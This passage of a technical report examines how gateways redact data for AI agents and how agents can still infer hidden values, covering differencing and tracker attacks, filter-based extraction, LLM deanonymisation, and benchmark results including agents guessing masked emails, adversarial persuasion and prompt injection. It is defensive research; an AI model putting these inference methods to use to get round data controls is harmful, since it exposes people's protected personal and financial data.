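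MuleSoft's *MCP Personally Identifiable Information (PII) Detector Policy* describes a gateway filter that gives away more. The filter searches tool calls and results for personal information. In its strictest mode, "Reject", it blocks a result that contains any, but the error message tells the caller what it found:

```json
"findings": [
  { "pii_type": "Email", "masked_value": "****@example.com" },
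  { "pii_type": "SSN", "masked_value": "***-**-*789" }
]
```

The agent doesn't receive the result, but it learns that the result contained an email address and a US Social Security number. It also learns the email's domain and the last three digits of the number, which cuts the possible nine-digit combinations from a billion to a million.

The filter uses the same format when it blocks something the agent tried to send. Returning the findings is harmless then, because the agent wrote the text itself, and the details help it correct the call. For tool results, the gateway should return a general error and keep the findings for administrators.

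A company may want to conceal that a whole resource exists. MCP Tool Shop's *Policy & Redaction* describes db-cluster, a data package whose administrators can make a resource's existence "visible" or "hidden". If an agent tries to read a protected resource marked visible, it gets an "access denied" error that names the resource. If the resource is marked hidden, it doesn't appear in lists.

Every part of a system has to apply the distinction between visible and hidden resources. db-cluster rightly removes warnings that mention hidden resources, but its data provenance graphs replace hidden items with the label "[Access restricted]". An agent that reads such a graph can therefore tell that a hidden item exists, even though the lists omit it.

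db-cluster also offers agents two tools that explain or test policy decisions and return the name of the rule that applied. These are handy for debugging. But a rule called `deny-northgate-lawsuit` would reveal the lawsuit, so an administrator should either choose neutral names or reserve the tools for people.

### Health records and government documents

FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health records, has codes that explain why a value is absent. One code means nobody asked the patient, another means the patient declined to answer, and `masked` means the value is unavailable for security or privacy reasons. A doctor who sees `masked` next to a patient's medication knows to ask about it before prescribing something that could interact with it.

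A code on each record can leak information in the same way as a list of redacted fields for each record. If a clinic's system puts `masked` only where a value exists, an agent can tell which patients have a value in that field. The system can prevent this by using `masked` for that field in every record the agent reads. The code is still accurate when the field is empty, because whether a value exists is also private.

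The US Freedom of Information Act requires a federal agency that deletes part of a released document to indicate how much it deleted and under which legal exemption, at the place of the deletion if technically feasible. The agency may leave out this notice if the notice itself would harm an interest that the exemption protects. Similarly, a gateway should tell the caller about redactions by default, except when the notice would itself reveal protected information.

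In extreme cases, agencies refuse to confirm or deny that any records exist. This is called a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in the 1970s in a secret attempt to raise a Soviet submarine. The response works only if agencies also give it when they have no records. Otherwise, it would reveal that records exist.

The comparison is limited because people usually request a few documents and read the markings themselves, whereas an agent can collect thousands of notices in an hour and compare them. This could reveal a pattern across a whole ledger, even if each marking reveals very little in its own document.

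### Recording redactions in the audit log

An operator needs more detail than the agent. If a supplier complains that the agent mentioned its tax number, the company has to find out whether the gateway removed that field. OpenPort's audit record, which holds the redacted paths but not the values, should also name the policy mode. The agent's credential must not give access to this record, so that the gateway can give the agent a fixed list and keep the exact list of redacted paths for the operator.

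For a call that returns 100 transactions, an entry based on OpenPort's format might look like this, with the policy version and the counts added for the example:

```json
{
  "action": "agent.transaction.list",
  "status": "success",
  "key_id": "key_17",
  "details": {
    "policy_version": "2026-03-01",
    "result_count": 100,
    "redacted_fields": { "counterparty.tax_id": 97, "memo": 61 }
  }
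}
```

The counts would be unsafe in the agent's response, but in the log they help the operator notice faults. If a developer renamed `tax_id` and the hide-list no longer matched it, the logged count for `counterparty.tax_id` would fall from about 97 per call to zero. An administrator could set an alert for that drop and might catch the leak the same day.

Counting by field also keeps the entry short. Zhu and colleagues want a size limit on audit details, and listing each redacted value separately would add 158 items for this one call.

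The gateway should also log only the general form of a path, because a path such as `diagnoses.HIV.date` reveals as much to someone reading the log as it does to an agent. Millstone and colleagues advise keeping audit records minimal, separating them by tenant and deleting them fairly soon. They also point out that these records reveal how employees use their agents, and say that employers shouldn't use the records in employment decisions.

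In its default "Log" mode, MuleSoft's filter lets personal information through to the agent and also writes the actual values to the log, so the company has a second copy to protect. The "Log and mask" mode masks the values in the log and masks results before they reach the agent.

### Choosing a design

The table compares five designs by what the agent, the operator and an attacker who controls the agent can learn from each. The operator's column covers only what the design itself provides.

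| Design | The agent learns | The operator learns | The attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list for each record | Which hidden values exist | The same, if the company keeps the agent's transcripts | Which records have the hidden fields |
| Fixed list based on schema and policy | Which fields it can't see | Which fields the policy withholds, but not how often | The names of those fields |
| Generic notice with every response | That the data may be incomplete | Almost nothing about a particular response | That some restriction applies |
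| Audit log only | Nothing | What the gateway removed | Nothing, unless the attacker can read the log |
| Silence | Nothing | Nothing, unless someone reruns the redaction | Nothing from the gateway, though public documentation may name the missing fields |

For most internal agents, the best choice is to give the agent a fixed list of fields subject to redaction and record the exact redactions in the audit log. This prevents the most common misunderstanding, and the fixed list reveals nothing about any particular record. Giving the agent a full list for each record is hard to justify, because it adds only information about hidden data.

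An agent that talks to customers is a different case, because it may repeat whatever it reads. Millstone and colleagues use the term "Honest Witness" for a reply that reveals the existence or category of protected data without giving the value. For example, a support agent that tells a customer "I can't see your fraud score" reveals that the company keeps one. A generic notice is safer for such an agent. Giving no notice makes sense mainly when even a hint of a restriction would do harm and nobody will rely on the agent's answer being complete.

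For the accounts agent, the gateway could add the following to every response, even one with no rows:

```json
"access": {
  "ledgers": ["L1", "L2"],
  "withheld_fields": ["counterparty.tax_id", "memo"],
  "note": "Withheld fields may or may not contain a value."
}
```

The developer should also instruct the agent that if a task depends on a withheld field, it should say so and stop looking for the value. Requests for access should go to someone in the finance department, who can weigh them against the reason for withholding the field.

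## What an agent can still infer from permitted reads

Removing a value, such as a tax number, from a response guarantees only that this response doesn't contain it. An agent looking for the value may still find it by predicting it from data it is allowed to see, or by calling a tool whose answers depend on it.

### Comparing two copies of the data

Noninterference, the property that keeps a redacted-field list safe, is a much stronger guarantee when it covers every call. Two copies of a database that differ only in their hidden values must then give the same answers to the same calls. If *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the copies and *c* is any sequence of calls, the rule is:

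```
visible(D₁) = visible(D₂)  ⇒  Observed(D₁, c) = Observed(D₂, c)
```

Suppose the copies differ only in Harbour Print's tax number, and Northgate's number falls between the two versions:

| Call | Copy 1: `EX-4821-7730` | Copy 2: `EX-9016-2254` |
|---|---|---|
| Read `tx_1042` | Seven fields, no tax number | The same seven fields |
| Count Harbour Print's payments where the tax number begins with `EX-4` | 1 | 0 |
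| Sort suppliers by tax number | Harbour Print comes before Northgate | Harbour Print comes after Northgate |

Someone who checked only the first call would conclude that the redaction works, but the other two calls reveal something about the number.

Researchers at SRI, a California research institute, developed the theory of noninterference, which engineers have used to verify military systems that hold data at several levels of secrecy. Few business systems could fully meet this standard. The finance department's rule that withholds payments to private individuals depends on the tax number, so changing Harbour Print's number to one that begins with `P-` would hide its payments from the agent. The department accepts that disclosure because it wants the agent to see only payments to companies. A company can realistically aim to list the disclosures it accepts and check that nothing else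 changes between the two copies.

### Two kinds of inference in the OBPE test

Millstone and colleagues saw agents get around redaction in two ways, one of which was to infer the hidden value. In four of 1,065 trials with OBPE fully switched on, the agent's final answer contained an exact email address that had never entered its context. The agent had built the address from a person's visible name and the organisation's usual format, as a person might guess `dana.reyes@example.com` for a colleague called Dana Reyes. Some agents did this while explaining why they wouldn't disclose the address. In two of the four trials, the prompt contained data-handling rules.

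In a separate trial, the agent filtered on a masked email field and reported how many rows matched. It found two addresses containing "@partner", then one with "yara" and one with "singh". The gateway hid the addresses in the response, but the backend still compared the real ones with each filter. The automatic check recorded no failure because no complete address appeared. Two language models judged the answers. One classified this as disclosing protected information, and the other as revealing only that such information existed.

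These cases need different remedies. If the agent learned the address format from permitted data, its guess would pass the two-copy comparison, because it would have guessed the same address even if the real one were different. Noninterference therefore doesn't stop an agent from guessing a hidden value that visible data predicts well. To prevent such guesses, the company would have to hide the name too, or accept that a work email address isn't secret from anyone who knows the name. The row counts would fail the comparison. Restricting filters can stop that leak, and would also stop an agent from confirming a guessed address by filtering for it.

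### Finding a hidden number with filters

The halving method that found Dana's salary in 17 queries works on any hidden number an agent can filter on. A nine-digit identity number has a billion possible values, and 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, so 30 yes-or-no queries are enough. At OpenPort's reference limit of 240 calls a minute, 30 queries take under eight seconds. A cap on total rows returned would hardly help, because the whole search returns at most 30 rows.

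Filters that match patterns can expose a field's values for everyone at once. The SQL condition `id_number LIKE '__7______'` finds every employee whose third digit is 7. An agent that can see the names in the results needs nine such queries for each position, since anyone who matches none of them must have the tenth digit. It can therefore recover every employee's nine-digit number with 81 queries, plus any needed to fetch extra pages of results.

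Microsoft documents this weakness in *Dynamic data masking*, which describes a feature that masks columns for users without permission to see them. In its example, a user asks for employees whose salary is above 99,999 and below 100,001. The database returns two names and shows both salaries as 0, but the user can tell that both employees earn 100,000. Microsoft says the feature prevents accidental exposure but doesn't stop someone who can write their own queries.

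Microsoft's *Masking Sensitive Data in Azure SQL* (2026) recommends the same feature as especially valuable for databases exposed to AI agents. It says applications cannot bypass the feature but doesn't mention inference through filters. The advice is sound if the agent can run only fixed queries, but an agent that writes its own filters is the kind of user Microsoft's documentation warns about.

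### How two permitted totals reveal one person's value

An agent that can see only totals can also uncover individual values. Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker* (1979), studied databases that answer statistical queries but reject those covering too few records. In their example, a college database holds records on 12 staff and answers only queries that cover between two and ten people. Without the upper limit, someone could subtract the salary total for 11 people from the total for all 12 to find the remaining person's salary.

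Dodd is the only female computer science professor, so the database refuses to give a total for that group. It does answer these two questions:

| Question | People | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| All women | 5 | $90,000 |
| All women except computer science professors | 4 | $75,000 |
| Difference: Dodd | 1 | $15,000 |

In a differencing attack, a caller subtracts the answer to one permitted query from the answer to another. The filter behind the second query is a tracker, which helps the caller calculate an answer the database refuses to give directly. In an example from AWS, the sales department's salaries total 1,000,000 with Jane and 950,000 without her, so Jane earns 50,000.

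Dodd's tracker works only for Dodd, but a general tracker works for anyone in the database. If *n* is the number of records and *k* the smallest permitted group, any filter *T* that matches between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* records will do. To find the total *q*(*C*) for a forbidden small group *C*, the caller calculates:

```
q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − [q(T) + q(not T)]
```

For the college, *T* can be "is a man", which matches seven people. The men plus Dodd earn $119,000, the women earn $90,000 and everyone together earns $194,000. Adding the first two figures counts Dodd twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the third leaves her salary of $15,000.

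Raising the minimum group size doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an analyst's agent can see only totals for the 230 unreconciled payments in L1 and L2, and the company sets the minimum at 45. A general tracker must match between 90 and 140 payments. L1 has 140 and L2 has 90, so the agent could use either ledger as the tracker. At the college, Denning and colleagues used two filters together to find Dodd's political contribution, even when every question had to cover between four and eight people.

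Finding a tracker is also easy. Denning and colleagues cite a study of a medical database in which ten or fewer characteristics were enough to uniquely identify 98 of 100 randomly chosen patients. Someone who knew ten characteristics of a patient could look for a tracker by trying every combination, which would take at most 1,024 queries. That was tedious in 1979, but an agent at OpenPort's reference rate would finish in under five minutes.

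### Refusing the agent's filters on hidden fields

The simplest defence against the salary and identity-number searches is to refuse any filter, sort or grouping that the agent writes on a field it can't read. Sorting reveals which values are higher, and grouping reveals which records share a value. The same rule should cover joins and text search. If text search includes the memo, an agent that can't read the memo can still search for "late fee waived" and see which payments match.

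An obvious objection is that a ban on filtering by hidden fields would break row-level policy. The finance department's own rule needs the tax number to withhold payments to individuals. Millstone and colleagues therefore suggest distinguishing conditions that the policy fixes from conditions that the caller controls:

| Condition | Written by | Field visible to the agent? | Gateway's response |
|---|---|---|---|
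| Tax number begins with `EX-` | Finance department | No | Apply it |
| Tax number begins with `EX-4` | Agent | No | Refuse the call |
| Amount is above €1,000 | Agent | Yes | Apply it |

The gateway can check the agent's conditions before it adds the policy's, so it can always distinguish the two. The finance department's condition is the same in every call. The agent can learn from it that every visible payee is a company, but can't vary it to narrow down a number. The refusal is also safe, because it depends on the field's name and not on what any record contains.

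Blocking searches by a hidden value also affects agents with a good reason to run them. An agent that reads a tax number on a paper invoice can no longer use it to find the supplier. The company could offer a separate tool that takes a supplier's name and a complete tax number and returns whether they match. At 20 calls an hour, trying all 100 million numbers for one supplier would take about 570 years. The same tool would be unsafe for email addresses, which an agent can often guess on the first attempt.

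This defence does nothing about trackers that use visible fields. Dodd's sex, department and position were all public, and only her salary was secret.

### Coarser counts and minimum groups

A gateway can return a range, such as "0–4" or "5–9", instead of an exact count. That would have hidden the difference between one match and two in the OBPE trial. Ranges help only if the gateway withholds the rows, because the agent could otherwise count them.

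Denning and Schlorer, in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (1983), warn that callers can sometimes undo rounding. Suppose an agent can still filter on salary and knows from the staff directory that the legal department has four people, not including Dana. It asks for this count:

```
department = 'Legal' OR (employee = 'Dana' AND salary >= 65536)
```

The answer is "0–4" if Dana earns less than €65,536 and "5–9" if she earns more. Denning and Schlorer point out that many attacks of this kind need "or" in the query, so a database that accepts only "and" can safely give more precise answers.

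Coarse counts make ordinary checks harder. The reconciler couldn't confirm that it had read all 230 payments if the system gave the total only as "230–234". Rounded figures may also not add up, and an accounts agent might report the mismatch as an error in the books.

Minimum group sizes prevent direct queries about one person, but they don't prevent differencing. According to Snowflake's *Aggregation policies*, the database merges groups below the minimum size into a remainder group with a blank label. If an agent asks for March spending by supplier and the minimum is five payments, a supplier with three payments is included in the remainder group. The agent can't report what the company spent with that supplier, and it might mistake the remainder group for payments with no supplier recorded.

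### Adding noise

Adding random errors to totals can hide one person's contribution. If every total has a typical error of 10,000, the difference between AWS's two sales totals has a typical error of about 14,000, so it gives only a rough idea of Jane's 50,000. But if the system draws a new error each time, an agent can request both totals 400 times and average the answers, which cuts the error to about 700. Denning and Schlorer therefore say that equivalent queries should always get the same noisy answer. This is difficult when an agent can express one query in many ways, which is another reason to limit the query language.

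Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for choosing the noise. It requires that including or excluding any one person barely changes the probability of any result:

```
P(result | data with Jane) ≤ e^ε × P(result | data without Jane)
```

The same must hold with the two datasets swapped. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. If ε is 0.1, including Jane can make a result at most about 11% more likely. Over ten such answers, the values of ε can add up to 1, and including her could then make the combined results about 2.7 times as likely. The system therefore needs to stop answering once a caller's total ε reaches a fixed limit.

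Snowflake offers differential privacy to protect against differencing. The feature blocks queries that return individual rows and makes every total inexact. That could suit an agent that studies salary trends, but not a reconciler, which has to match individual payments to the cent.

### Limits on related queries

A system can also compare each new question with those it has already answered. A simple version refuses a question if it covers more than a few of the same records as an earlier one. This would block the tracker that exposed Dodd's salary, but after giving a total for the whole company, the system would have to refuse almost every other total. Denning and Schlorer dismiss this method as having no practical interest.

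An "audit expert", which they credit to Chin and Ozsoyoglu, is more precise. It stores each answered total as a row of ones and zeros, with one column for each person, and works out what a caller could calculate by combining the rows. For the five women at the college, with Dodd in the last column, the rows would be:

```
all women                        1 1 1 1 1
all women except CS professors   1 1 1 1 0
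difference                       0 0 0 0 1
```

If a row has a single 1, the caller can calculate one person's value, so the system refuses the second question. The computation grows with the square of the number of records, which is manageable for 230 payments but slow for millions. The method doesn't catch approximate disclosures or values for pairs of people. Answers also depend on the order of the questions, so the system can refuse an agent a harmless total because of an earlier question.

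Millstone and colleagues list coarser counts, minimum groups and limits based on earlier queries as possible defences, but tested none of them. If an agent reads individual records, the company should start by refusing the agent's own filters on hidden fields, since this has few drawbacks and stops the fastest attacks. If an agent reads only totals, it still seems right to follow Denning and Schlorer's advice to combine a simple restriction with modest noise and to review the logs for suspicious sequences of queries.

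### Identifying people from redacted text

Language models can work out who a redacted text is about. Three studies from 2026 tested this on interviews that Anthropic had published without names. Li's *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) reports identifying the interviewees in six of 24 transcripts that mentioned specific research projects, by searching for the resulting publications. Lermen and colleagues report identifying nine of 33 scientists. Wen and Li's *AgentDoxx* (2026) searched all 1,250 interviews and reports 43 matches (3.4%) that passed its checks. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm these matches, because the dataset doesn't include the real names.

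Wen and Li generated 822 interviews based on real people who had described themselves on Reddit and linked to their own web pages. They removed names and other direct identifiers, then told models to identify each person. The five best of 15 configurations named the right person in 47% to 48% of interviews. Without web search, three open-weight models still named the right person in 15% to 28%, using what they had learned in training.

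They then tried several defences on 143 transcripts, all of which at least one model had already identified:

| Defence | Average share correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Presidio masks names, places and similar details | 62.0% |
| Presidio, then paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| Redaction of passages chosen by a model trained on earlier attacks | 35.1% |
| False details in place of real ones | 34.2% |
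| Privacy instruction in the prompt | 21.6% |

After Presidio's masking, at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of the transcripts. Presidio detects set categories such as names, but a job description, a project and a span of years can identify someone without a name. Using false details worked better, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and kept their original answer.

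The privacy instruction gave the lowest average, but it mostly changed what the models wrote. In 37% of the responses that withheld the name, the model had retrieved it while searching, and 58% of these responses still described the person in detail. Gemini 3.1 Pro never correctly identified anyone under this instruction, but it found the person while searching in 62% of transcripts, which a company judging the defence by the final answers would have missed.

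These percentages overstate the risk for most people, because everyone in the test had a public web page and had already written about themselves online. The models were also trying to identify people, which an accounts agent normally isn't. But Wen and Li cite a 2026 study by Ko and colleagues in which models identified people during ordinary analysis without being told to.

When an agent reads redacted case notes or interviews, its web search tool deserves as much attention as the redaction. Once the right person appeared in a search result, models identified them 91% of the time. Removing the search tool would prevent many of these identifications, but the agent could no longer look up public information its task might need.

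### Combining tools and remembering results

An agent can also infer hidden data by combining results from several tools, even if each result is harmless by itself. Suppose the accounting tool hides suppliers' names but shows the amount and date of each payment, while the email tool shows payment notices with the supplier's name, the amount and the date. If only one payment on 14 March was for €1,840, the agent can match it to the notice naming Harbour Print. A company should therefore review an agent's tools together and check which visible fields could link their results.

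Two agents can do the same by exchanging messages. OBPE applies the right policy to each agent's calls, but Millstone and colleagues don't claim that it controls what agents send each other or what a model infers across calls. If a payroll agent can message the reconciler, the company should assume that the reconciler may learn anything the payroll agent can read.

An agent with memory can combine answers it received at different times. Suppose an agent may see only the monthly payroll total and saves it in its notes. The total was €412,000 in February and €416,200 in March, and Dana's arrival was the only staff change. The agent can work out that Dana's first monthly salary was €4,200, even though it made only one permitted query each month. A limit on related queries would have to cover at least as long a period as the agent's notes, and AgentCore's 24-hour history is too short.

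An agent's notes can also preserve data that a later policy hides. If the finance department starts hiding tax numbers on 1 April, an agent that wrote some down in March can still read them. Thornton and colleagues exclude this problem from their design, which controls the documents a model receives but not what it repeats from earlier context.

The company can treat saved notes as another data store behind the gateway. Each note would list the resources and fields it came from, and the gateway would check that list against the current policy whenever an agent opened the note. A summary that draws on 50 records would need the restrictions of all 50, so agents would lose access to many harmless notes. For the reconciler, it is simpler to delete the notes when the month's work is finished and read the ledgers again if a question comes up.

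## What tests of these controls have measured

The most thorough test of narrowed and redacted reads is the OBPE benchmark. Millstone and colleagues gave agents office tasks on mock business systems, with and without the gateway, and recorded what data reached the model and how much work the agents finished. Tests of other designs are smaller or cover different controls.

### How the OBPE benchmark worked

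The benchmark has 71 tasks in 35 groups, with each group containing variations on one scenario. Agents worked on mock versions of Jira and ServiceNow filled with invented records. Every trial started with a fresh copy of the records, so an agent's actions in one trial couldn't affect another.

Four models ran the agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Each model worked under three configurations:

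- **Raw:** a short prompt about the agent's role and tools, with no gateway.
- **Prompt only:** the same, plus six data-handling rules in the prompt.
- **Prompt and OBPE:** the six rules, plus the gateway.

Sonnet ran under five more configurations that tested parts of the design, bringing the total to 17 combinations of model and configuration. Each combination ran three times on each of the 71 tasks, for a total of 3,621 trials.

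The main safety measure is what Millstone and colleagues call a "deterministic trace failure". A trial fails if its log contains any of these events:

- Protected data entered the model context.
- An exact protected value appeared in the agent's final answer.
- A forbidden change took effect in the backend.

Software can find all three in the logs without interpreting what the agent meant. The last event concerns writes and was much rarer than protected data entering the context.

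The main measure of usefulness is "safe-useful" completion. A trial counts only if it has no trace failure, the agent finished and attempted the expected tool call, and a judge model found that the agent did the permitted work without revealing a protected fact through paraphrase. Claude Opus 4.8 was the main judge, and GPT-5 judged the same trials separately.

### Results with and without the gateway

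The table gives the results across all four models, with Opus 4.8 as the judge where a measure needs one:

| Outcome | Raw | Prompt only | Prompt and OBPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any trace failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data in context | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact value in final answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Protected fact revealed in any form | 30.0% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Forbidden change in backend | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
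| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe-useful | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

Much of the fall in trace failures from 57.6% to 0.2% only confirms that the gateway removed the data its policy specified. Without the gateway, the mock systems return whole records, so an agent that opens the right ticket receives its protected notes however carefully it follows the prompt. The final answers are a fairer comparison because a prompt can influence them. The gateway reduced exact disclosures in those answers from 3.7% to 0.2%. The two remaining disclosures were email addresses that agents had guessed from permitted data.

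The safe-useful figures are skewed in the same way, because a prompted agent that reads a protected note fails this measure even if its answer reveals nothing from the note. A company concerned only with what its agents tell people would therefore see a smaller benefit than the rise from 22.0% to 58.9%. Counting the read as a failure still makes sense, because data in the context can also leak through a later tool call.

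The gateway also stopped agents from completing some tasks, and the overall fulfilment rate fell from 79.1% to 60.9%. How much it fell depended partly on what the policy did with the call:

| Intended treatment of the call | Tasks | Fulfilled with OBPE |
|---|---|---|
| Pass it unchanged | 5 | 90.0% |
| Narrow it or redact the result | 54 | 71.7% |
| Deny it | 10 | 0% |
| Hold it for approval | 2 | 0% |

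The scoring required agents to complete the requested operation even when the policy forbade it, so agents using the gateway could not succeed at the last twelve tasks. On the other 59, they succeeded about 73% of the time. The gateway lowered the success rate on those 59 tasks by between about 2 and 22 percentage points, depending on how many of the twelve the prompt-only agents completed. A company should expect some loss of legitimate work, but these figures don't establish how much.

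### Why the paired estimates are smaller

The percentages above count every trial equally, which gives more weight to scenarios with many tasks. Of the 35 scenarios, 23 have a single task, while the largest has 12. Millstone and colleagues therefore base their conclusions on a paired estimate, which compares each task with itself under the two configurations and then gives every scenario the same weight:

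```
reduction = average over scenarios of
            [ average over that scenario's tasks of
              (failure rate without OBPE − failure rate with OBPE) ]
```

Suppose OBPE cut failures by 80 points in a scenario with 12 tasks and by 20 points in a scenario with one. Averaging over the 13 tasks gives about 75 points, but averaging over the two scenarios gives 50. Twelve versions of one problem provide less evidence than twelve different problems, so the average over scenarios is a better guide to how OBPE would do on a new scenario.

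| Effect of adding OBPE to the prompt | Gap in raw percentages | Paired estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer trace failures | 57.4 points | 41.2 points | 27.7 to 54.9 |
| More safe-useful trials, judged by Opus 4.8 | 36.9 points | 21.8 points | 9.5 to 35.2 |
| More safe-useful trials, judged by GPT-5 | 32.3 points | 19.1 points | 6.9 to 32.2 |

The intervals are wide because there are only 35 scenarios, but none includes zero. For trace failures, OBPE did better in 23 of the 34 scenarios with usable comparisons and tied in the other 11. The estimated reduction ranged from 32.4 to 49.3 points across models.

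### What each layer added

In a separate comparison, the researchers kept Sonnet's six prompt rules and added OBPE's controls one layer at a time. They first added record controls, which can deny or hold a call, narrow its query and filter the returned rows. They then added field masking together with a write guard, which removes fields that the agent may not change.

| Controls in place | Trials with no trace failure | Task fulfilled | Safe-useful |
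|---|---|---|---|
| Record controls | 46.7% | 75.1% | 21.8% |
| Plus field stripping | 69.4% | 70.0% | 37.6% |
| Plus field masking and write guard | 88.6% | 65.7% | 51.9% |
| Plus pattern masking | 100.0% | 66.2% | 63.0% |

With the prompt rules alone, 38.1% of Sonnet's trials had no trace failure, and adding record controls raised that share by less than nine percentage points. Many of the secrets were inside records the agent was allowed to read. Field stripping removed protected notes from those records, masking hid email addresses in a staff directory, and pattern masking hid credentials in text that stayed visible.

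With every scenario weighted equally, field stripping reduced the failure rate by a further 9.9 points, masking and the write guard together by 7.8, and pattern masking by 11.5. These gains depend on the tasks and on the order in which the researchers added the layers. Record controls would matter far more in a company whose main risk is an agent reading payroll data it shouldn't.

The perfect score in the last row applies only to the secrets planted in these tasks. Automatic detection did much worse on the more varied text in Vats and colleagues' test. The benchmark also doesn't separate the effect of row caps from that of the other record controls, so a company can't use it to decide whether 100 rows is a better limit than 500.

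Sonnet's results also suggest that the gateway works without the six rules in the prompt. When the prompt left the rules out, 59.5% of trials had a trace failure, and OBPE reduced that share to 1.0%. When the prompt included them, OBPE brought the share down from 61.9% to zero.

### A model that reviews answers

A company could instead have a second model check what the agent writes. In this setup, the agent, Sonnet, kept full access to the data, and Claude Haiku 4.5 read each of Sonnet's messages and either passed or replaced it.

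| Sonnet's results | With reviewer | With OBPE |
|---|---|---|
| Trace failure | 58.6% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| Safe-useful | 19.7% | 63.0% |

The reviewer could not prevent most trace failures because it reviewed each message only after the data had entered the context. It also completed less work than OBPE, partly because it sometimes replaced a useful answer with a refusal. It needed 930 extra model calls over 213 planned trials, or more than four per trial, while OBPE needed none. The test covers only one reviewer, and a stronger model might replace fewer good answers, but it would still act too late to keep data out of the context.

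### Agents under pressure

In twenty of the tasks, an attacker played by Claude Opus 4.7 could rephrase its request after each reply for up to 15 turns. The attacker caused a trace failure in 173 of 231 completed prompt-only trials (74.9%) and 2 of 227 with OBPE (0.9%). According to the main judge, agents revealed a protected fact in 39 prompt-only trials and 3 with OBPE.

The attacker tried to persuade the agent to misbehave. It didn't know how OBPE worked and didn't probe the software that translates calls for the backend. The result is therefore good evidence about persuasion, but little evidence about an attacker who looks for bugs in the gateway.

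### How far the OBPE results apply

Redpanda sells a product based on OBPE, and its staff designed the tasks, wrote the policies and ran the test. They reduced the risk of bias by setting the tasks, prompts and scoring rules before the main run and by releasing the transcripts and code. Still, the policies suited the tasks unusually well, and a company would have to write its own policies for data that wasn't arranged for a test.

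The policy should act in all but five of the 71 tasks, and five is too few to estimate how often the gateway would interfere with ordinary work. The mock systems also leave out rich text, deeply nested records and attempts to reach another customer's data.

The backend query fault affected 116 trials, and leaving them out lowers the estimated reduction in failures from 41.2 to 40.5 points. Another 39 trials, most of them attacks, never finished. Under the least favourable assumption about the missing results, the reduction is still 33.8 points.

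In the trials that both judges assessed, they agreed 87.2% of the time on whether the agent had completed its task and 94.5% of the time on whether it had revealed a protected fact. No person resolved the disagreements. GPT-5 was both a judge and one of the four models tested, so it judged some of its own work. The safe-useful figures are therefore less certain than the counts of data entering the context.

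Newer models have since replaced all four. A better model might follow the six prompt rules more reliably, which would narrow the gap in final answers, but it might also guess hidden values more often. The finding that stripped fields stayed out of the context is the least likely to become outdated, because it depends on the gateway, not the model.

### What OpenPort's tests cover

Zhu and colleagues tested whether OpenPort's reference software follows the specification. They did not test whether agents can do useful work through it. Version 0.1.0 passed 20 unit tests and a check of six required endpoints, the addresses where programs send requests. The unit tests included 80 malformed requests, none of which caused an internal server error.

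| Control | Status in version 0.1.0 |
|---|---|
| Tenant boundary | Tested |
| Maximum query window | Tested |
| Rate limit | Partly tested |
| Complete audit records | Planned |
| Field redaction | Named in the test method, but absent from the reported results |

The query-window test matters because the OBPE results don't include one. It confirms that the software enforces the maximum number of days, but it can't show whether an agent that hits the limit sensibly splits its query or gives up and reports that a payment doesn't exist.

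The gap in redaction is more serious for anyone planning to rely on that control. A company that adopts the reference software should write its own tests with realistic records, including nested fields and error messages.

### AC4A, AgentGuard and two tests of whole calls

Sharma and Grossman evaluated AC4A's tree of permissions with two demonstrations. In the first, which protects the history of a tic-tac-toe game, AC4A blocked requests to list past games until the user granted read access, and still blocked requests to delete them afterwards. In the second, an agent books a flight using a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet. The agent could search flights once it had permission, but AC4A blocked it from reading the credit card. Both demonstrations worked through tool calls and through a browser. Sharma and Grossman report no success rates.

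Luo and colleagues compare AgentGuard's features with those of other systems but report no experiment, so there is no measured evidence that it prevents leaks or lets agents still do useful work.

Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, tested a different use of attributes. For each tool call, a language model answers five set questions, such as whether the arguments fit the user's request. Fixed rules then permit or deny the call based on the answers. The researchers ran 7,545 prompt-injection cases on each of two main models, using the public benchmarks AgentDojo and AgentDyn:

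| Model | Attacks that succeeded, before and after | Tasks completed under attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 26.5% → 0.0% | 62.4% → 50.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 2.9% → 0.1% | 62.8% → 53.9% |

The six remaining MiniMax cases were false alarms, in which the attacker's text appeared only in the model's reasoning and no malicious call ran. Task completion fell much more on open-ended work than it did on average. With Qwen, it fell from 69.1% to 19.2% on GitHub tasks and from 45.1% to 9.3% on shopping tasks.

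MetaPermit's decisions also varied between runs. When Ma and colleagues submitted each of 50 requests 20 times, the final decision was the same every time for only 42% of them, though a model that decided directly was less consistent, at 32%. An agent could therefore sometimes get a refused call through by repeating it.

*AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that issues a short-lived, signed permission for each approved call and checks whether sensitive arguments, such as a payment recipient, come from a trusted source. On AgentDojo, the system cut the share of attacks that succeeded against GPT-5.4 from 33.2% to zero. When there was no attack, it reduced the share of tasks completed by 7.2 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 3.1 points for GPT-4o. On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, the reductions were 5.9 and 11.7 points. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences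 may be chance.

Neither MetaPermit's test nor AgentCap's measured row caps or field redaction. They are useful mainly for estimating what it costs to refuse whole calls.

### Added delay

Checking a written rule takes very little time. In AgentCap, issuing a permission took a median of 66.9 microseconds and verifying it took 79.9, so together they add about 0.15 milliseconds to a call.

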